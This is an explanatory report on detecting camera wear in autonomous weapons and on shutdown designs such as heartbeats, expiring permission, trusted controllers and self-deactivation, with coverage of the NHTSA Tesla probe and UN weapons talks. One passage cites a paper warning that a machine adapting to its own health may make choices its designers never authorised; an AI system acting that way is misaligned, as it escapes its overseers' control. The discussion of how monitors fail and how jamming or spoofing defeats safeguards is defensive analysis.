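Suppose there are ten independent features. A healthy picture has a *d*² of about 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A crack that moves one feature by five standard deviations adds 25, which is easy to detect. Slight haze that moves all ten features by 0.3 standard deviations each adds only 0.9, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

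The method can catch faults that no designer thought of, but it also reacts to the first snow of the year or a new type of truck. It can miss a camera that has tilted slightly, because the picture is still sharp and ordinary. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence that the camera is worn.

### An alarm for slow drift

A change too small to detect in one picture may be obvious after a month. The cumulative sum test adds up small excesses until they are unlikely to be chance. Suppose a sentry camera photographs its reference board every day, and *xₙ* is the blur on day *n*, measured in standard deviations above its level when the camera was new. The test keeps a running sum,

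*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ*₋₁ + *xₙ* − *k*),

and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is the part of each day's reading that the test ignores. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so months of good readings do not build up a credit that delays the alarm later.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a slight loss of focus that raises the camera's average reading to 0.75 gives an average excess over the allowance of 0.25 a day. The sum then takes about 5 / 0.25 = 20 days to reach the threshold. Readings of 0.9, 0.4, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.75 in the first five days would give sums of 0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.25. None of these readings is suspicious alone, because a healthy camera's reading exceeds 1.1 about one day in seven.

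The 20-day figure does not account for random variation. With normal random variation, the average is about 17 days, because the sum cannot fall below zero after a run of low readings. Random variation also causes false alarms. A higher threshold makes them rarer but delays the real alarm, as the table shows for the same allowance. The figures come from a standard approximation and assume readings on different days are independent.

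| Threshold | Average time to detect the change | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 days | 4 months |
| 5 | 17 days | 2.6 years |
| 8 | 29 days | 52 years |

An army with 1,000 such cameras would get about one false alarm a day at a threshold of 5, but only about 19 a year at a threshold of 8. The higher threshold seems worth the extra twelve days of delay, unless the cameras control weapons that can fire without approval. The test is far better than an alarm for any single reading above 3, which would give each camera a false alarm about every two years but take 82 days on average to detect the same change.

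SAS, which makes statistical software, publishes tables of these average times to help users choose a threshold. Individual times vary widely around the average. In an example from SigmaXL, another software maker, false alarms come after 370 samples on average, but half of them come within 255. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting the allowance to half the size of the change to be detected, so an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations is best for a change of one standard deviation. With a smaller allowance, the system can detect smaller changes but reacts more slowly to large ones.

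Real wear may be gradual rather than sudden. If the blur rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, it takes 50 days to use up the allowance and, without random variation, about 30 more to reach the threshold of 5.

Weather is a bigger problem, because it makes readings on consecutive days similar. One foggy week with readings of 1.5 would add 7 to the sum and set off the alarm. The system could skip foggy days or subtract a nearby camera's readings from its own. It should not update its baseline for normal blur every week, because the test would then never detect the slow rise in the example, which is only 0.07 a week.

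### Forecasts of remaining life

The next step is to predict when a part will become too worn to use. Suppose a camera keeps 60% of the contrast of a fine pattern at one inspection and 57% a year later, and the detector needs 50%. At that rate, the camera has 2.3 years left. But if each measurement could be off by one percentage point in either direction, the remaining life could be anywhere from 1.2 to 8 years. More measurements would narrow the range, as long as the wear stays steady.

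The evidence from real cameras is mixed. Pandey's model estimated a camera's age in test cycles fairly well from its sharpness, while Alfuqara found too little wear to make any prediction. Estimating a camera's remaining life, rather than its age, also requires knowing how worn it can get before detection becomes unsafe. Sudden damage, such as a crack, can't be forecast from a trend. Forecasts are most useful for planning repairs, and a system would still need other methods to detect existing faults.

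### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitor

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead, and a person has to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether this software works.

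NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded the Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage. NHTSA lists nine crashes, which together killed one person and injured another, and plans to analyse six more incidents.

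In the crashes reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which the car also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began to develop an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when the update went out or which cars had it. NHTSA's document closing the first stage also cites Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading the cameras, eliminates the problem of glare.

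NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests that the alert may be part of the problem. In 2024, an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the software missed more real cases as a result. As in the cumulative sum test, a less sensitive detector annoys the driver with fewer false alarms but leaves less time to react.

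Eight of the answers, including those on alerts and false detections, were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September. The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026, with no recall. The answers may never become fully public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) concerns an earlier reply from Tesla that is entirely confidential.

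The nine crashes are evidence about glare, fog and airborne dust, not ageing cameras. They also don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the software warned drivers correctly. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. But glare is a large and sudden change, and software that misses it seems unlikely to do better at detecting a lens that gets slightly hazier each month.

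### Ageing-aware autonomy

Most of these methods alert a person or a maintenance system that a part is wearing out. *Machines that know they are aging* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) proposes that the machine should also use this information in its own planning. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that has inspected pipelines for two years. Its battery has lost capacity and its depth sensors have drifted, but its software still plans each mission as if the vehicle were new.

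The term "agnostic collapse" describes a gradual loss of capability that passes a critical point without any single part failing or any ordinary diagnostic alarm going off. The machine may keep attempting tasks that its hardware can no longer do reliably, or it may switch to a safe mode far too early and waste the capacity it still has.

One proposed system rates power, sensing, memory and computation from 1 (healthy) to 0 (failed), and updates the ratings using models of how each part wears. As the ratings fall, it switches to simpler neural networks, plans less far ahead and prioritises the most valuable tasks. Later it saves resources, and finally it shuts down everything except a minimal core. These changes are mostly gradual and begin before a complete failure.

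The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Chin and colleagues mention simulations of a marine vehicle whose performance started strong and then declined steadily, but they give no figures. "Collapse" seems a strong word for a steady decline. They also acknowledge that models of wear are less accurate in some conditions than in others, and that constant monitoring uses computing power that is already running short.

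They also warn that a machine that adjusts its decisions to its estimated health may make choices "neither anticipated nor authorised by their designers". They want explicit, auditable criteria for every change of mode, safe default settings, and human confirmation where possible.

The warning is especially relevant to weapons, which the article does not discuss. A simpler network might reduce the load on a worn processor but confuse friendly and enemy trucks more often, when the camera is also at its worst. Getting the most use out of the remaining hardware is a sensible aim for a machine that inspects pipelines, but it could be the wrong aim for an armed one. The health rating might be better used to decide when the weapon should stop.

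### When the monitor wears out too

Several of these methods depend on the parts they are supposed to check. An image-quality monitor gets its images through the same worn lens as the detector, so if a scratch hides a friendly marking, the monitor cannot detect the marking either. If the monitor and detector run on the same chip, a stuck bit can corrupt both the detector's output and the monitor's health score.

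A separate monitor helps less if it can fail for the same reasons as the camera. At the earlier rate of one hidden fault per 50,000 hours, a camera has a 16% chance of a fault within a year. If its monitor has the same chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail within the year is 2.6%. If half of the camera's faults come from moisture that also ruins the monitor, that chance rises to about 9%. Such shared causes are realistic, since Chin and colleagues point out that salt damages both sensors and the circuits around them.

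The reference can age as well. If a test lamp dims by 5%, the camera appears to have lost 5% of its sensitivity. The Landsat 8 satellite has a similar problem, so it carries two panels that reflect sunlight into its imager. Its operators use one panel regularly and the other only about twice a year, so the second ages much more slowly and they can use it to check the first. A sentry camera could have a spare lamp or a covered reference board for the same purpose.

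People can also test the monitor by deliberately creating a fault. Each day, software could insert a stored picture with known blur and check that the alarm responds. This would catch a monitor that had stopped working, but not a problem in the lens, because the stored picture does not pass through it. To include the lens in the test, an inspector could hold a slightly frosted filter in front of the camera, but this requires a visit to the machine.

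## What shutdown designs have been proposed, and would they work?

No single kill switch is reliable enough for a weapon that may be wearing out unattended. A remote stop command cannot reach a weapon whose radio link has failed. A weapon that disarms when it loses contact is safer for friendly troops, but an enemy can turn it off with a jammer. A time limit needs neither a radio nor a working health monitor, but the weapon stays dangerous until the time runs out. The best precedent is a treaty on land mines, which limits how many may stay active and for how long. No comparable numerical limits exist for autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments put off deciding whether new rules for them will be binding.

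### Commands, heartbeats and permission to fire

The most familiar design is the remote stop command, which an operator sends by radio to disarm the weapon. If no command arrives, the weapon stays armed. Scharre pointed out in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) that a software kill switch helps only while the communication link works and the weapon still responds to commands. The Patriot crews of 2003 had physical access to their system and could disable it by hand to prevent further shootdowns, but nobody can do that with an uncrewed ship in mid-ocean.

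Age can undermine both of Scharre's conditions. A corroded antenna can break the link, and a processor with a permanent fault may never carry out the shutdown command. The command is more reliable if it bypasses the main computer and goes straight to a switch that cuts power to the firing circuit.

A heartbeat signal makes disarming the default. The operator's station sends a short message at regular intervals, and the weapon disarms if several in a row fail to arrive. If the station sends one message a second and the radio loses 10% of them at random, a weapon that disarms after three missed messages in a row would do so needlessly about 78 times a day. If it waited for ten, false stops would happen about once in 350 years, but the weapon would also stay armed for ten seconds after the link really failed. Real losses tend to come in groups, for instance when a truck parks in front of the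 antenna, so false stops would be more frequent than these figures suggest.

A heartbeat shows only that something is transmitting. If a computer sends it automatically, the weapon stays armed even when the operators have left. Requiring someone to press a button every few minutes would solve this, but that person would have to stay at the desk all night.

Permission that expires needs less attention. An operator authorises the weapon to fire for a fixed period, such as eight hours, after which it disarms unless the operator has renewed the permission. Short radio failures during that period therefore do not disarm it. The design depends on a clock. An error as small as Patriot's, a third of a second in 100 hours, would not matter, but if the clock stopped, the permission would never expire. A second, independent timer would guard against this.

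The same faults can occur in all three designs, but with different effects. Suppose a signal has to pass through five parts, from the operator's button to the switch in the firing circuit, and each part works 99% of the time. All five then work about 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, a weapon that relies on a stop command fails to stop when ordered, while one that relies on a heartbeat is disarmed when its owner needs it.

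Some attacks happen too fast for any of these signals to help. At talks in Geneva that ended on 4 September 2026, delegates discussed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person could hardly intervene meaningfully, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The objection is convincing for the first shot but weaker for later ones, which a stop command could still prevent.

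Restarting a stopped weapon can be dangerous too. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot launcher in automatic mode fired as soon as an officer took it off standby. A weapon should therefore discard its old targets when it restarts, and wait for a separate order before firing.

### Limits inside the machine

A trusted controller is a small program that runs beside the complicated vision software and is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. It checks a few conditions and takes over if the main software breaks one of them. In an aircraft, it might level the wings and fly home. In a sentry weapon, it would hold fire. A flying munition cannot stop in midair, so its safe action might be to crash in an empty area that people chose before launch.

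If the trusted controller and the main software use the same scratched lens, the controller cannot distinguish friends from enemies any better than the main software can. But it can enforce limits that do not depend on the camera, such as where the weapon may fire, at what hours and how many times. Some limits can be mechanical, such as a metal block that prevents a sentry gun from turning towards a public road even if every chip in the gun has failed.

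Scharre also proposed "human circuit breakers", in which a person would halt a weapon system if it began to fail. The idea comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms helped send the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% within minutes, and regulators later introduced rules that halt trading when prices plunge.

A trusted controller could make this easier by pausing the weapon after each attack until a person has reviewed what happened. The sentry weapon in the earlier example, which makes a wrong attack every two days, would then make one wrong attack instead of about 15 in a month, provided the reviewer recognised the mistake. However, an enemy could send a decoy to trigger the pause, then attack while the weapon was paused. Pausing only after three or four attacks would make this harder but also allow more mistakes.

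Reduced operation begins when a health monitor raises an alarm, for example because a camera's blur has slowly increased. The weapon stays partly active. It might keep watching the area but need a person's approval to fire, or fire only at nearby targets. A small focus shift would wipe out the half-metre marking at 500 metres. At 100 metres, the marking is about 18 pixels wide and probably still visible, but waiting until an attacker is that close leaves very little time to respond.

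False alarms need not take up much camera time under this design. With the higher alarm threshold from the earlier example, an army with 1,000 cameras would get about 19 false alarms a year. If each one took a camera out of armed use for a week, the army would lose about 0.04% of its camera time. With the more sensitive threshold, which gives about one false alarm a day, it would lose about 0.7%. Because wear is slow, the army has time to arrange a replacement, so it has little reason to keep a weapon armed after an alarm of this kind.

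### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

Self-destruction and self-deactivation both end a weapon's working life at a planned time, without a command. In self-destruction, a timer sets off a charge that destroys the weapon. If the timer or the charge fails, the weapon may stay armed. In self-deactivation, the weapon becomes inert because a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out. No mechanism has to work at the planned time, and if the part wears out early, the weapon usually becomes safe sooner.

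Self-destruction and self-deactivation both have drawbacks. An explosion can injure bystanders, and few owners would accept it for an expensive ship or vehicle. A deactivated weapon still contains its explosives, which a child might find or an enemy might reuse.

A weapon with solar panels or a generator might never run out of power. Its designers could give the firing circuit a separate sealed battery that lasts about three months and that nothing on the weapon can recharge. The cameras would keep working after this battery ran out, but the weapon could not fire until someone came to fit a new one. That person could also clean and test the lenses. The shutdown date would vary with temperature and use, which affect battery life.

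### Mines as a precedent

Rules for mines already specify how reliable such mechanisms must be. The mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as amended in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that at most one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

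For 10,000 mines, this means up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If self-destruction only just meets its target, the back-up has to disable 990 of the remaining 1,000, or 99%.

A good design makes it unlikely that two safeguards will fail together and leave the weapon dangerous. For example, if a mine's trigger and self-destruct timer share one battery and it dies early, the timer stops but the mine can no longer explode. An autonomous weapon would benefit from the same arrangement, in which any fault that blocks the stop mechanism also blocks the trigger.

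The stricter target is hard to verify directly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one mine in 1,000 still works, engineers would have to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. They need only 29 successful tests to show that at least 90% self-destruct, and about 300 to show that the back-up disables 99% of the rest. Testing the two mechanisms separately therefore requires far fewer tests, but it is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently or if one failure makes the other less likely. Few armies could afford even 300 tests of a large autonomous weapon, though they could test its battery and firing switch that often.

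These are design targets, and results in the field can be worse. The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense put their failure rate at about one in 10,000, which would have left about 12. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that clearance workers in one part of Kuwait had found far more than that. Self-destruction therefore failed more often than claimed, but it is unclear how many of the mines found could still explode when someone stepped on them, because some may have had dead batteries.

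On 2 December 2025, a memo from the US Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, withdrew the previous administration's policy on anti-personnel mines and ordered a new one within 90 days. Its interim rules set no express geographic limits on use. They still ban the use of mines without self-destruction and self-deactivation, except for a few used in mine-clearance training. All activated mines, whether placed by hand or scattered from a distance, must be designed to destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them.

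The interim rules also address ageing by requiring a programme of checks on stored mines, "particularly the reliability of self-destruction mechanisms and self-deactivation features". The checks matter because the armed forces are to scrap only mines that are inoperable or unsafe, so many old ones will presumably stay in stock. The memo also encourages the purchase of systems that troops can activate remotely when a threat appears and deactivate when it subsides, but these would bring back the problem of the lost radio link.

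The precedent has limits. Thirty days is a reasonable life for a minefield but not for an uncrewed ship designed to spend a year at sea. A time limit also does not protect friendly troops on the first day. Mines do not identify their victims, so the rules for them limit how long the danger lasts but do not address the risk of misidentifying a friend as an enemy.

### The four tests

The table compares the seven designs in four difficult situations. It assumes that the heartbeat and expiring-permission designs use a switch that needs power to keep the weapon armed.

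| Design | Radio link lost | Switch worn | Fault the monitor misses | Enemy wants the weapon off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop command | Stays armed | May stay armed | Works if a person notices | Enemy has to forge the command |
| Heartbeat signal | Disarms within seconds | Usually disarms | No effect | Jamming disarms it |
| Expiring permission | Disarms at expiry | Usually disarms | Limits how long harm lasts | Enemy has to jam until expiry |
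| Trusted controller | Still works | May be unable to stop the weapon | Limits area, time and number of shots | False position signals may trigger it |
| Reduced operation | Works, but cannot ask a person | May be unable to stop the weapon | No effect | Dazzling the camera may trigger it |
| Self-destruction | Still works | May stay armed | Limits how long harm lasts | Enemy has to wait |
| Self-deactivation | Still works | Still works | Limits how long harm lasts | Enemy has to wait |

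Disarming a weapon that loses its radio link is safer for friendly troops because operators can no longer correct it. They cannot send it the route of a friendly patrol, remove from its target list a type of truck that an ally has started to use, or stop it after a mistake.

Disarming on lost contact may leave the people a weapon guards unprotected. Even if the link works 99% of the time in quiet weeks, an enemy with a jammer can choose when it fails, so the weapon might be off during nearly every attack. Scharre also notes that autonomous weapons are attractive partly because radio works badly in some places, such as under water. A weapon that needs a constant heartbeat would be almost useless there. Expiring permission is a reasonable compromise if it lasts slightly longer than the usual interruptions. Neither design would have helped with the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, because that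 drone had no link to an operator.

A switch that must close to stop the weapon can decay unnoticed because it is normally idle. A switch that must stay closed to keep the weapon armed is safer, since a broken wire or dead power supply then disarms the weapon. This switch can still fail dangerously if its contacts weld together. Wiring two in series reduces that risk, because either one can disarm the weapon. If each has a 1% chance of being stuck closed and they fail independently, the chance that both are stuck is 0.01%. The chance is higher if a shared cause, such as salt water, damages both.

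Regular tests matter as much as the type of switch. As with cameras, daily tests would leave a hidden fault far less time to do harm than yearly tests. Nobody can test a self-destruct charge without destroying the weapon, so engineers have to test samples and assume that the rest have aged the same way.

If the monitor misses a fault, reduced operation never begins and the heartbeat signal continues as usual. Safety then depends on limits that apply even when no fault is detected, such as permission that expires. If nobody noticed the fault, the sentry weapon that makes a wrong attack every two days would make about 3.5 wrong attacks on average before a one-week permission expired, and 0.5 before a one-day permission expired.

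These figures hold only if operators test the camera before they renew the permission. An operator who renews it every morning without a test would allow 15 wrong attacks a month, the same as with no limit. Photographing a reference board just before each renewal would reveal many kinds of wear, but not all.

Any automatic stop gives an enemy a way to disable the weapon. A jammer can block a heartbeat signal, a laser can dazzle a camera and set off a health alarm, and false satellite navigation signals can make the weapon appear to be outside its permitted area. If the weapon instead relies on a remote stop command, jamming can block that command and leave a malfunctioning weapon armed.

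Secret codes make a stop command hard to forge, and a number that changes with each message prevents an enemy from recording a real command and sending it again. But if a whole fleet shares one code, one captured weapon may reveal it. Scharre warns that hacking becomes more dangerous as weapons become more autonomous, because an enemy only has to change a weapon's general instructions, not steer it. A forged order to stop is usually less harmful than a forged order to attack, so designers could make a weapon easy to stop and much harder to re-arm.

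A sentry gun at a remote post could combine several designs. Its permission to fire might expire after a day, and operators would renew it only after a successful camera test. The firing circuit would need power from a separate, sealed battery, and the gun would pause after each attack. A post under frequent attack might have to give up the pause. A loitering munition's short flight and single warhead already limit the harm it can do, so it mainly needs a safe way to end the flight if it finds no suitable target.

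### The American directive

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This is in effect an expiring permission, although the directive leaves the time and area to commanders.

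Other clauses call for clear procedures to switch functions off, and for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive does not prescribe a particular kind of switch. It also makes clear that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never attacking. This reflects the military's dilemma, since a weapon that always holds fire is safe for friendly troops but useless.

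The directive has become less explicit about lost links. The 2012 version stated that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not choose new targets by itself if it loses communications. The 2023 version has no such clause, though it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. The 2023 version also does not specify whether a fully autonomous weapon should be disarmed if it loses its link.

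The directive has no clause on ageing or maintenance, but worn hardware fits its definition of failure, which includes "degradation or loss of intended functionality". Before a weapon enters service, officials must confirm that a system is in place to monitor changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use. A hazy lens changes the data inputs, so a careful official could apply this clause to wear. But the clauses on further testing refer to changes in the weapon's design or operational environment, and gradual lens wear changes neither.

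The directive does not cover mines, so American policy sets a 30-day limit for a simple mine but no fixed limit for an autonomous sentry gun. The difference is partly justified because a gun is easier to recover and repair than a scattered mine, but it is harder to justify when nobody visits the gun for a year.

### The UN draft text

A group of government experts has been negotiating possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the CCW. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, says that states should ensure these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Self-neutralisation means that a built-in mechanism makes the weapon inoperable without destroying it.

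Because the clause says "and/or", a weapon with only a remote stop command would satisfy it, even if the weapon stayed armed whenever its radio failed. So would a weapon with only a timer, which nobody could stop early. A stronger clause would require both a way for people to stop the weapon and an automatic stop that does not depend on the radio link.

The December draft also calls for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, but gives no figures. In the September talks, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, acknowledged that the measures then under discussion set no maximum area or time. The ICRC considered all of them necessary as a minimum, but Canada did not think states were obliged to apply them all together. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential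 safeguards optional.

The December draft does not mention ageing or maintenance. It calls for states to test and evaluate weapons before use and, "as applicable", throughout their life, which could include old weapons. But its example of a test is a realistic simulation, and a simulation with perfect images would not reveal a scratched lens. The draft also calls for a legal check after modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, but wear, which can have the same effect, would not normally be called a modification.

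The group revised its text several times in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a version dated 5 June, draft reports from July and September, and a final report. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the July draft. It supports a requirement that the functions that identify, select and attack targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also supports testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". These clauses would cover ageing indirectly, because a weapon that identifies trucks less reliably each year would eventually fail to meet them.

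In another United Nations transcript of the September talks, Russia's delegate objected to such wording, saying that the meaning of predictability, traceability and explainability is unclear and that agreeing even to mention them would be problematic. Pakistan's delegate replied that people can judge a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent. This argument is especially strong for ageing hardware, because a commander who relies on last year's test results may be wrong about how the weapon behaves now.

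The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 countries had agreed on the text, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the final version lacked important paragraphs. The transcript of that meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not list those paragraphs, so the December clause on deactivation may have been changed or removed.

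### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the countries in the CCW failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that they extended the expert group's work through 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries, including the United States and Russia, were able to block a treaty mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result "watered-down". The Swiss president of the conference defended it as a significant step forward.

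Supporters of binding rules argue that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose their own targets. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counts 98 countries that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The limit on targets would reduce the risk to civilians, but it would not protect a friendly tank from a weapon with a worn camera.

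The United States prefers voluntary norms and argued in September that some of the proposed paragraphs misstated the law or exceeded the group's mandate. Russia says that existing law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It sees no convincing case for more restrictions. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the condition of the camera, but it does not specify how often someone must test a stop switch or how long a weapon may remain armed without contact. States are unlikely to agree on such details before 2028.
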